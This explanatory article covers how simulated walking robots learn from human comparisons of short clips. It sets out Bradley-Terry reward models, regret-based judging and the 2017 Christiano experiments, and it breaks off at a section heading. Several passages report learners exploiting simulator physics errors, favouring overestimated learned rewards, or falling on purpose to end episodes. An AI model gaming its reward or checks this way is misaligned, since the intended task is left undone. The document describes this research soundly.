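# Teaching simulated robots to walk from human comparisons of short clips

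## How can a simulated robot learn to walk from compared clips?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act by asking a judge which of two examples of its behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A programmer normally writes the formula for that reward. In the preference-based method, no one writes a formula, and the judge, who may be a person, a program or an AI model, watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one of each pair. The learner has to learn to walk from a few hundred or a few thousand of these answers.

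Simulated walking robots are a common test for these methods, partly because each robot comes with a hand-written reward. Researchers can withhold that reward during training and use it afterwards to check how well the robot walks.

### One robot, the Walker

Walker2d is a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. According to its documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, it has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, with a motor at each of the six hinges between them. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the controller receives the *state*, 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the six hinges, and nine velocities. It outputs the *action*, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the motor torques. The function that turns a state into an action is the *policy*. In current work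 the policy is a neural network, and learning to walk means finding good weights for it.

In each attempt, called an *episode*, the Walker starts upright, with a little random disturbance, and has 1,000 time steps, or eight seconds. The episode ends early if the torso sinks below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres, or tilts by more than one radian (about 57 degrees).

At each time step the standard task pays this reward:

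reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright, and the speed is in metres per second. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. A Walker that stands still for the full eight seconds gets a return of about 1,000, and one that walks at a metre per second gets about 2,000. One that lunges at two metres per second and falls after the first second gets 375. The torque penalty barely affects these totals, because running all six motors at full strength subtracts only 0.006 per time step. Learning algorithms usually *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ to the power *t*, where γ is slightly below 1.

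Later sections also need the notion of *advantage*, which Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define along with the other basic terms. Write V(s) for the return that a policy can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) for the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference:

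A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Swinging a leg forward in time to catch the body may earn almost no immediate reward but still have a large advantage, because the robot would otherwise fall.

### Why not just write the reward?

Designing a reward for walking is harder than the one-line Walker2d formula makes it look. The formula's bonus for staying upright is already a sign of trouble, because standing is not walking. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) points out that a reward's designer has to consider both the final behaviour and how learning progresses on the way there. For instance, diving forward briefly produces forward speed, and a one-legged robot called the Hopper can get stuck doing it, as *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement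 Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes.

A learner can also solve a task by a trick the task's designer didn't intend. *dm_control* (2020), the guide to DeepMind's collection of test robots, calls it "surprisingly easy" to write such a task and adds that learners are very good at exploiting errors in the simulated physics. To address this, DeepMind's team ran several learning algorithms on every task and revised the tasks until the physics held up and at least one algorithm solved each benchmark task properly.

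Even a reward with no loopholes can leave out most of what people mean by good walking. DeepMind's simulated humanoid gets its reward for moving at a target speed, even if it runs backwards or sideways. The Walker2d reward formula has no penalty for limping.

A person could instead show the robot what to do, which works for a robot arm that they can take hold of and move. For the Walker, they would have to set six torques 125 times a second, and *dm_control* notes that people cannot solve many such tasks with ordinary input devices. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about bodies unlike ours, and adds that people also struggle to judge whether a single action in a single state was good.

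People could instead score each clip, but they would have to keep their scale consistent. A judge who gave a shuffling gait a 6 on Monday would have to decide what a slightly better shuffle should earn on Thursday, after seeing two hundred other clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on robot tasks. They describe this from experience and don't measure it, though it is easy to believe. Comparing clips also doesn't require the judge to be skilled at moving the body in question. The 2021 survey offers the analogy of a sports coach, who can usefully correct an athlete without being able to perform at the athlete's level.

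Each comparison gives the learner at most about one bit of information. It doesn't show how much better the chosen clip was, or which part of the clip decided the choice. The learner therefore needs many comparisons, and much of the research since 2017 has tried to reduce that number.

### Once round the loop

Christiano and colleagues set out the procedure that most later methods keep, changing one part or another. For the Walker it goes like this.

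1. **Moving.** The policy drives the Walker for a while and the program records the states and actions. At the start the network's weights are random, so the Walker twitches and falls over.
2. **Comparing.** The program picks two short stretches of the recording, called *segments*, and plays them to the judge as clips. The clips of Christiano and colleagues lasted one to two seconds, which on Walker2d would be 125 to 250 time steps. The judge picks one, or declares a tie, or says that the two are impossible to compare, in which case the program drops the pair.
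3. **Fitting.** A second neural network, the *reward model*, assigns a number to each state and action. Training adjusts it so that the segment the judge preferred tends to get the higher total. (The usual link between totals and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the next section explains.)
4. **Improving.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of the reward model's numbers, just as it would with a hand-written reward. The improved policy then produces new movement for step 1.

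In their system these processes ran side by side, so that the policy did not have to wait for the judge.

A reward model is used because a learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated experience, which is too much for a person to watch and score. After learning from a small sample of human feedback, the reward model can score every time step. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. Some later methods drop the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

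People need to keep comparing new clips as the policy improves, because the first clips all show the robot falling over. From these, the reward model can learn that some ways of falling are better than others, but nothing about strides. Once the policy starts to produce movements unlike any that have been compared, the reward model's estimates for them are unreliable. Some will be too high, and an algorithm that maximises the estimated reward will favour those movements. New comparisons correct the estimates for the movements the policy now produces. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour.

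### Four distinctions that later results depend on

*On-policy* methods update the policy using only movement that the current policy has just produced, then discard that movement. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Christiano and colleagues used for their robots, works this way, as does its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Off-policy* methods, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), store old movement and keep learning from it, including movement from earlier versions of the policy. Reusing old movement reduces the amount of simulation needed, but when the reward is learned, the stored rewards come from an older reward model and become outdated whenever the model changes. This is roughly why the 2017 work favoured TRPO's family of methods, which is more robust to a changing reward.

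Whether a method is *online* or *offline* is separate from whether it is on-policy or off-policy. An online method collects new movement and new comparisons while it trains, as in the loop above. An offline method learns from a fixed dataset, so if no clip in the data shows a decent stride, no comparison can favor one. SAC, for example, is off-policy but usually run online.

*Sample efficiency* is the performance a method reaches per step of simulation, and *feedback efficiency* is the performance it reaches per comparison. A method can improve one while worsening the other, for example by training ten times longer on the same 500 answers. When the judge is a person, feedback is usually scarcer than simulation. The contractors who judged clips in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer on average, so a thousand comparisons would take about 50 to 85 minutes of a person's time, while extra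 simulation takes only computing time.

### The standard robots

Nearly all the locomotion results in this field come from a handful of robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how jointed bodies move and collide. Two collections of tasks run on it. OpenAI Gym dates from 2016, and the Farama Foundation now maintains it as Gymnasium. The DeepMind Control Suite (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) has its own versions of most of the same robots and later added a four-legged one.

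| Robot | Body | Motors (Gym type) | Motors (DeepMind) | Numbers sensed (DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a plane | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| HalfCheetah, or Cheetah at DeepMind | two legs, moves in a plane | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Walker2d, or Walker at DeepMind | two legs, moves in a plane | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Ant | four legs | 8 | none | none |
| Quadruped | four legs | none | 12 | 58 |

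(For the Quadruped, *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) gives 78 sensed numbers where *dm_control* gives 58.)

The two collections also score robots differently. DeepMind's rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every time step and its episodes always run for 1,000 steps, so returns fall between 0 and 1,000. The Cheetah's reward, for example, is its forward speed divided by 10 metres per second, capped at 1. A DeepMind robot that falls over stays on the floor and earns little or no reward until the episode ends. Gym's Hopper and Walker2d start a new episode after a fall, and their returns are not limited to 1,000.

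These differences affect how well algorithms perform. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, ran the same algorithms on both Hoppers, 30 times each. SAC solved the Gym version but struggled with DeepMind's. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the environment, did at least as well as SAC on the Gym Hopper but earned no reward on DeepMind's. Removing the Gym version's rule that ends an episode after a fall hurt only MBPO, so that rule, the most obvious explanation, does not seem to account for the whole difference. A ranking of methods on one Hopper is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on the other, and this may also be true of comparison-based methods.

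Versions differ within a collection too. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d, the left foot had about twice the friction of the right, and version 5 gave both feet the same friction.

The robots are old by machine learning standards, but researchers still use them. *The Laplacian Keyboard* uses Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, and *TwinJEPA* (October 2026) tests a preference-based training objective on Walker and Cheetah.

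### Before 2017

Learning from comparisons predates its use on walking robots. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) presented a method designed for swarms of small robots, where nobody can write a reward for one robot because the goal is defined for the whole swarm. The judge compared whole runs. In one test, a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors had to cross a maze within 2,000 time steps. The program grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each run by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster, and learned a weight for every cluster so that better runs got higher weighted sums. It then searched for a new policy that scored well and differed from those already recorded, and submitted it to the judge. The robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for a search that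 consulted the judge about every candidate.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), from the same group, chose each new demonstration by how useful the judge's answer was likely to be. The group tested this on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. About 15 comparisons were enough to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. Both papers end with the idea that a judge may like or dislike a run because of one fragment of it.

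In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed a judge pairs of short segments that began from the same state. Most segments lasted ten or twenty time steps, though those for balancing a bicycle lasted 300 because the steps were tiny. They assumed that the judge had a target policy in mind and preferred whichever segment was closer to what that policy would have done. They then inferred the target policy from the answers, without learning a reward. The method worked on all four of their test problems. On the hill-climbing car, 50 well-chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

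None of this work involved a walking robot. The closest was Wilson and colleagues' acrobot, which has two links and one motor and swings itself up into a handstand. In all three papers, a program made the judgments in place of a human expert. Christiano and colleagues later described this early work as relying on hand-coded features. That description fits Wilson and colleagues, whose policy for driving a car up a hill used chosen powers and products of the car's position and speed, but Akrour and colleagues built their clusters from raw sensor logs to avoid needing the knowledge that hand-coding features requires.

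The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues differed from earlier work mostly in scale. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, and had people do the judging. They let the two segments of a pair start from different states, since a complicated robot is hard to reset to a chosen pose. They also used short clips instead of the whole runs that Akrour and colleagues had used. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times the human effort.

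## How do comparisons become a reward function?

A judge only picks one clip over another, but the learning algorithm needs a number for every state and action. To turn the judge's choices into numbers, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula treats clips much as the Elo system treats chess players. In Elo, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other, and each result adjusts both ratings.

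### From scores to probabilities

The reward model gives each state s and action a a number r̂(s, a), where the hat marks a learned estimate. A clip's score R is the sum of those numbers over its steps. If two clips score R₁ and R₂, the Bradley-Terry model gives this probability that the judge prefers the first:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) to the power x. The right-hand version is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, so only that difference affects the probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

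For example, two clips might have three steps each (real ones are longer). The reward model gives the steps of the first clip 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, so it scores 2.1. The steps of the second get 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, so it scores 1.3. The difference of 0.8 makes P, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip, 0.69.

Training then needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit the answers. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

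loss = −(μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P))

The two μ's record the judge's answer. If the judge chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the judge chose the second, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. The logarithm is natural. If the judge in the example picks the first clip, as the model predicts, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the judge picks the second clip, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. Minimizing the total loss over all comparisons is the same as looking for the reward model under which the collected answers are most probable.

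The gradient of the loss is P − μ₁ with respect to R₁ and μ₁ − P with respect to R₂. If the judge prefers the first clip, as the model predicted, these are 0.69 − 1 = −0.31 and +0.31. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the first clip's score and lowers the second's. If the judge prefers the second clip, the gradients are +0.69 and −0.69, and the scores move the other way. When the model has already predicted the judge's answer with 99% confidence, the scores barely change.

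A clip's score is the sum of its three steps' scores, so each comparison pushes all three equally, regardless of which step impressed the judge. The comparison also affects the scores of similar poses in movement that nobody has compared, because it changes network weights that determine those scores too.

The network can be small. The one used for the 2017 robots had two hidden layers of 64 units. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (July 2026) still treats this kind of step-by-step reward model as the standard, and fits it to 50-step segments from HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d.

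### What the answers leave open

If the reward model adds the same constant c to every step, both scores in a pair of 125-step clips rise by 125c. The difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the predicted answer. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't determine c, no matter how many are collected.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain why this matters when episodes can end early. The Walker shows the effect well. Compare a Walker that walks at one metre per second for the full 1,000 steps with one that lunges at two metres per second and falls after 125. The standard reward strongly favours walking. Here is what happens to the two returns after subtracting a constant from every step:

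| Subtracted from every step | Steady walk | Lunge and fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 375 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 2 | 0 | 125 |
| 3 | −1,000 | 0 |

Somewhere just below 2, falling over becomes the better plan, because each further step lowers the total reward and the robot does best to end the episode quickly. A large positive constant causes the opposite problem. Under the standard reward, a Walker that runs at two metres per second and falls after 750 steps earns 2,250, more than the 1,000 for standing still. Adding 10 to every step makes standing still better, by 11,000 to 9,750, even though the judge's answers fit all of these rewards equally well.

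If every episode runs for the same number of steps, as in the DeepMind tasks, the constant adds the same amount to every return and does no harm. Christiano and colleagues replaced the early endings in their Gym robots with a penalty for leaving the permitted range. They gave a different reason for the change. Ending an episode when the robot falls reveals something about the task, and they wanted human answers to be the only guidance. Knox and colleagues suspect that the constant-shift problem is part of why fixed-length episodes became common.

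Their own remedy keeps the early endings but adds dummy steps after them, each with a reward fixed at zero. A clip in which the robot falls after 50 steps then has 50 steps whose reward includes the constant and 75 whose reward doesn't, while a clip without a fall has 125 that include it. The constant no longer cancels, so the answers provide some information about it. In their grid-world experiments, learning from summed reward did "catastrophically poorly" without this fix.

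*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem for the more general case. If the judge can compare fragments of any length, including a single step against nothing at all, and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, then infinitely many answers determine the reward of every possible step. Comparing one step with nothing fixes the constant because it shows whether that step is worth more than zero, but it is hard to imagine showing a person that comparison.

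The theorem also depends on the judge making mistakes. If a judge who sees the same pair many times picks the first clip 69% of the time, the scores must differ by 0.8. A judge who picks it every time reveals only that the first clip's score is higher, and the learner can double all its rewards and fit the answers even better. In some environments, as Skalse and colleagues show, error-free answers still determine the reward up to its scale, but in others they leave much more about it undetermined.

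An example from Knox and colleagues, adapted to the Walker, shows that error-free comparisons of outcomes may not determine what the robot should do. Suppose a leap lands well only half the time, a fall is worth -10, and an ordinary step is worth 0. The robot should leap if a good landing is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. An error-free judge gives the same answers in both cases, preferring the landing to the ordinary step and the ordinary step to the fall. This matters in practice because programs that stand in for human judges often answer without error.

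Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned reward to an average of zero and a constant spread before they pass it to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Otherwise the reward's level could drift each time the network trained on new answers, without changing the network's predictions about the judge. The scale matters because an algorithm's settings suit rewards of a certain size.

Normalising the learned reward to an average of zero sets its additive constant, but not necessarily to the right value. Below-average steps then earn a negative reward, so if falling ends the episode, a clumsy Walker could still gain by falling. The 2017 robots avoided this only because their episodes had a fixed length.

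### Ties and careless answers

The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, but the loss can handle one. When the judge calls two clips equally good, μ₁ and μ₂ are both one half. In the example with scores of 2.1 and 1.3, the gradient for the first clip's score becomes 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19, so training lowers that score and raises the second clip's until the two are equal. Current work still allows ties. In *MAPL* (2026), a method for robot locomotion, the AI judge is prompted to answer 0 or 1 to name the better trajectory, or 2 if they are "equally preferable".

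The program drops a pair when the judge answers "can't tell", because a judge who can't make sense of a clip has given no evidence about its score. A tie, by contrast, is evidence that the two scores are close.

They also train several reward models, three by default, instead of one. Each model learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some appear more than once and others not at all. The program normalises the models' outputs before averaging them, because otherwise a model that happened to produce larger numbers would dominate the average. Where the models disagree, the comparisons so far are not enough to determine the reward, and the program uses that disagreement to choose new clips for the judge.

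Overfitting is a risk with so few answers. For each network, the program holds back 1/e of the data (about 37%) and adjusts a penalty on large weights so that the loss on the held-back answers stays between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Finally, they allow for carelessness. In the plain formula, a judge hardly ever picks the worse clip when the gap is large. Real people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time:

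P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

In the example, this only changes 0.69 to 0.67, but it matters a lot when the gap between the scores is wide. If the first clip leads by 10 points and the judge picks the second, the plain loss is 10 and the push on the scores is close to its maximum of 1. With the allowance, P′ can't fall below 0.05, so the loss can't exceed 3.0. The push drops below a thousandth, which in effect treats the answer as a mistake.

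It is less clear that people need this allowance. Knox and colleagues added one to their models of human answers and fitted its size to the data instead of assuming 10%. Adding the allowance didn't improve the predictions at all. But they had already removed the data of participants who misunderstood the task or made an obviously bad choice, so there may have been few careless answers left to explain. They also note that the 2017 paper doesn't include an explanation of where the 10% came from.

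### Do people add up rewards?

Everything so far assumes that a judge compares two clips by their total reward. Knox and colleagues keep the logistic formula but reject the total, because it leaves out where a clip starts and ends. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because its car hasn't hit anything yet.

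A Walker can get into the same position. Suppose there are 500 steps left in the episode and the best possible policy runs at two metres per second, earning 3 per step. In a one-second clip called the sprint, the Walker covers the ground at that speed but pitches further and further forward, and by the last frame nothing can save it. In another, called the recovery, it starts off balance, gets its feet under itself and ends up steady, having averaged half a metre per second. With made-up but plausible values:

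| | Sprint | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the first state | 1,500 | 1,330 |
| Reward collected in the clip | 375 | 190 |
| Best possible return from the last state | 25 | 1,120 |
| Regret | 1,100 | 20 |

A judge who adds up reward picks the sprint, 375 to 190. Most people would presumably pick the recovery.

*Regret* is the return that the clip's actions threw away. In a simulator without randomness, it is the best possible return from the first state, minus the reward collected and the best possible return from the last state. The general definition uses the advantage from the Walker's introduction, now measured against an optimal policy, which the star indicates:

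regret = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)) = −Σ A\*(s, a)

The sum runs over the clip's steps. For each step, V\*(s) is the best possible return from the robot's state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the best possible return once it has taken action a there. An optimal action has a regret of zero and any other action has a positive regret. The regret model then puts regret into the logistic formula, with the sign turned round because less is better:

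P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Regret also depends on the constant that doesn't affect comparisons of summed reward. If every upright step is worth more, a fall loses more reward, so the predicted answers change. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers from a judge who follows the regret model always identify the set of optimal policies, but that answers from a judge who adds up reward might not.

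*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) builds a loss for training the policy directly on regret. It points to tasks that give a reward only at a goal. In these tasks, two clips that stop short of the goal both have a total reward of zero, even if one robot was heading towards the goal and the other away from it.

### The evidence from people

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by having workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare clips of a delivery van moving on a grid of 100 squares. Each move used fuel, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Participants learned these rules and drove the van themselves, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The 50 of 143 participants who passed checks on understanding and attention gave 1,812 answers.

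On answers held back from fitting, the average loss was 0.69 for guessing 50-50, 0.62 for summed reward, and 0.57 for regret. Regret does better than summed reward, but neither predicts people very well, since a loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of roughly 0.57. A more flexible model, which could weight the parts of regret separately, reached 0.55. It weighted the value of the last state 0.94 times as much as the reward collected, and the value of the first state about half as much. So people did look ahead, but they made less allowance for a bad start than the regret model assumes.

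The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, which helps tell the models apart but makes the gap between them look larger than it would on random pairs. But they also collected a second batch of pairs purely to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random behaviour on the first batch. With enough of the combined answers, both models led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model did so more often when there were few answers.

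A grid of 100 squares is also very different from a Walker, and instructions may affect people's choices as much as instinct does. The contractors in 2017 were instructed, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Walker, they were to favour movement to the right and use height to break near-ties, so a contractor who followed those rules would choose the sprint. Knox and colleagues themselves expect training and interface design to influence how people judge.

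Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a judge may not know what an optimal policy would do. Few people could say whether a stumbling two-legged robot with six motors could still recover. Their alternative adds the reward in the clip to the return that the policy on screen would earn afterward. This seems more realistic, since a viewer might guess that return from watching the policy. But their tests on Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer don't show that people judge this way, because a program generated the answers using the same assumption.

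### Why adding up reward works anyway

Regret is also hard to compute because it requires the best possible return under a reward that is still being learned, and that return changes whenever the reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated it on their grid, using a reward made of six features. Most locomotion methods still add up reward, and they work, which is puzzling if people don't judge that way.

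Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. If people judge by regret and the learner fits a sum of per-step numbers to their answers, those numbers approximate optimal advantages, which the learner then treats as rewards. With exact advantages this does no harm, because the best action in every state earns zero and every other action earns less, so the optimal policies stay the same. It can even help, because a bad step is penalized immediately rather than when the robot falls. In simulated grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from these numbers than from the true reward.

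The constant causes trouble again because real estimates aren't exact, and equal-length comparisons don't force the best action's number to be zero. Knox and colleagues looked at loops, stretches of behaviour that end in the state where they began. If some loop has a positive total, the learner can collect reward forever by repeating it and will avoid ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will try to end the episode. This rule predicted the direction of 73 of the 75 performance differences they found in 1,080 runs. A walking stride is very nearly a loop, so a Walker with a slightly negative total per stride could get more reward by falling over to end the episode. Appending zero-reward steps after the end of an episode reduced the error but didn't remove it.

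The dispute also affects experiments without human judges. If a program judges by summed reward, a method that assumes summed reward will look better than it should. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore has its simulated judge compare whole trajectories instead of short segments. When two trajectories start in the same state and run until the episode ends, in a simulator without randomness, summed reward and regret give the same answer because no future rewards remain to be counted.

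## Can the learned reward replace the hand-written one?

Most later work starts from the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, in which people taught simulated robots to move. DeepMind (2017), which worked with OpenAI on the experiments, described the learner as training on a "reward predictor" instead of on rewards collected from its environment. Newer methods need fewer comparisons but keep many of this system's parts and some of its problems.

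### How the 2017 system worked

The system ran three processes in parallel: moving the robot and improving the policy, choosing clips, and refitting the reward model. The policy learner was TRPO. Its policy outputs a probability distribution over motor torques, and the robot uses a random draw from it, so it sometimes tries new movements. After each batch of movement, TRPO estimates the advantage of every action and makes the better ones more likely. It also limits how much the distribution can change in each update, which is the "trust region" in its name. Because the policy changes gradually, it keeps experimenting for a while, which is usually enough when the reward is fixed. But when the reward is changing, the policy may settle on one gait before the reward model has learned that another is better. The team therefore added a small entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping the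 torques random. This was the only TRPO setting they adjusted.

A quarter of the comparisons came from a policy with random weights, before it had learned anything. With a budget of 700, that means 175 comparisons of robots flopping about. After that, the rate of questions fell in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of time steps so far. After two million steps the judge got questions half as often as at the start, and after 18 million a tenth as often. The early answers gave the policy a usable reward to begin with, and the later ones covered movement that didn't exist yet at the start.

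To choose which pairs of clips to show the judge, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Each of the three reward models predicted the judge's answer for every pair, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give the first clip a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 chance of winning, the pair ranks high. If all three give it a 0.5 chance, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, even though each prediction is as uncertain as possible. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would help the learner.

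The clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which the paper gives as 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. In the current version of Walker2d, 60 steps take only about half a second, so perhaps the videos ran slower than the simulation.

### Taking the hints out of the tasks

In environments where a fall ends the episode, such as Gym's Walker2d, any reward model that outputs only positive rewards will teach the policy to stay upright, even without guidance from the person comparing clips.

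Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how much this hint can be worth. They were studying imitation learning, in which a network learns to tell an expert's movement from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for fooling it. They froze this network before it had learned anything, so that it gave every movement a 50% chance of being the expert's. With their formula, that pays the same reward at every step:

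−log(1 − 0.5) = 0.69

The Hopper still reached a return of about 1,000, a third of the expert's, and did better than a policy that had copied the expert's demonstrations. But a Hopper that stands still for a full episode also gets about 1,000, from its bonus for staying upright. The policy may therefore have learned little more than how not to fall, even though a results chart would show it a third of the way to the expert's return.

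Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using fixed-length episodes, so their learner had to infer the penalty for falling, like the rest of the reward, from the comparisons. Fixed-length episodes are also the default in imitation, an open-source library that includes the 2017 method. The library blocks training with such methods on tasks with early endings unless the user overrides the check. Its developers point out that in some common tasks, a learner can succeed by "learning a single bit: the sign of the reward." HalfCheetah never had early endings, and a companion project called seals offers fixed-length versions of several other robot tasks.

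Kostrikov and colleagues had a different remedy. They also learned a reward for the state after the episode ends. This stops an algorithm from gaining or losing because its rewards happen to be positive or negative. The ending still reveals part of the task, as the library's developers note, but every algorithm can now use that information equally well.

The team also removed the penalties for large torques from the Gym rewards. This made the test fairer, since a person watching a clip can't see torques, but also easier than teaching a physical robot, where effort uses energy and wears out parts. People can notice effort when it shows in the movement. In *LEMUR* (2026), one of the researchers compared 200 pairs of Cheetah clips, preferring calm, low-effort motion, and a policy trained on those answers moved in a low crouch and covered less ground.

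### Eight robots and 700 answers

In five of the eight tasks in the 2017 paper, a simulated robot (the Hopper, Walker, Cheetah, Ant or Swimmer) had to travel. In the other three, an arm had to reach a target, a cart had to balance a pole, and another cart had to balance two linked poles.

People answered 700 comparisons per task. In other runs, a program answered 350, 700 or 1,400, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward, and in a third set the robots trained directly on the true reward. Each curve for the program and the true reward averages five runs, but each human curve shows only one. Contractors who knew nothing about the method judged six of the tasks, and one of the researchers judged the Cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short. On the Hopper, one contractor deviated from the usual labelling schedule, which made progress irregular.

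With 700 answers, robots trained on the learned reward performed nearly as well on average as those trained on the true reward across all eight tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as answers generated by a program to equally useful. Some of that range may be due to chance, since each task had only one run with human answers.

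On the Ant, training on human answers worked much better than training on the program's. The contractors had instructions to prefer an Ant that was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both Ants were upright or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for being upright, but it helped less. Christiano and colleagues describe the instruction as useful *reward shaping*, which means rewarding intermediate steps toward the real goal. An Ant on its back can't learn much about running, so it makes sense to get it upright first. The advantage here came from the contractors' instructions, and a programmer could presumably have achieved something similar by raising the upright bonus.

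With 1,400 answers from the program, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward. This is odd because the answers contain strictly less information than the reward they come from. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave positive rewards to behaviour usually followed by high reward. This is plausible, because when a judge prefers a clip, the steps just before a good stride also get credit, so the policy gets its reward sooner.

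One conference reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues called the result "highly unexpected" and didn't find the explanation satisfying. Another suspected that people judge by something closer to long-term value than to reward. That might help explain the Ant result, but not this one, because here the judge was a program that added up true reward. The runs with a learned reward also had the extra entropy bonus and a normalised reward scale, so a simpler possibility is that the reward was not the only difference between the two sets of runs.

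### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part contributed, Christiano and colleagues changed one part at a time and retrained the robots, with 700 answers from the program and five runs for each version.

On some tasks, choosing clips by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by several of the same people, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that choosing by disagreement was no better than random selection. It also slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it.

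The paper plots results for a version with one reward model and a version with no penalty on large weights, but doesn't discuss either. The version with one model also had to choose its clips at random, because choosing them by disagreement requires more than one model, so its results don't isolate the effect of using one model.

In one version, the program gave the learner each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the robots, even though an exact score contains far more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because reward totals vary enormously in size. If the model is off by 10% on a clip worth 100, the squared error is 100, while mistaking a clip worth 1 for a clip worth 4 gives a squared error of only 9. Training on exact scores therefore mostly reduces errors on the few largest totals,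 whereas training on comparisons only requires the model to score the better clip higher.

**Comparing single moments.** When each clip was only one time step long, performance was much worse than with normal clips. The researchers estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The loss came from how little each answer covered, one step instead of up to 60. It did not come from people struggling to judge a Walker's motion from a still picture, because the judge in this test was a program that could read the exact reward of any moment.

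Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. They also took less extra time to judge than one would expect, because even with very short clips people needed a while to work out what they were looking at. Judging time grew in proportion to clip length only above a certain length, and the team chose the shortest length in that range.

**Asking all the questions at the start.** This version did badly, for a reason that affects every method of this kind.

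### Why early answers go out of date

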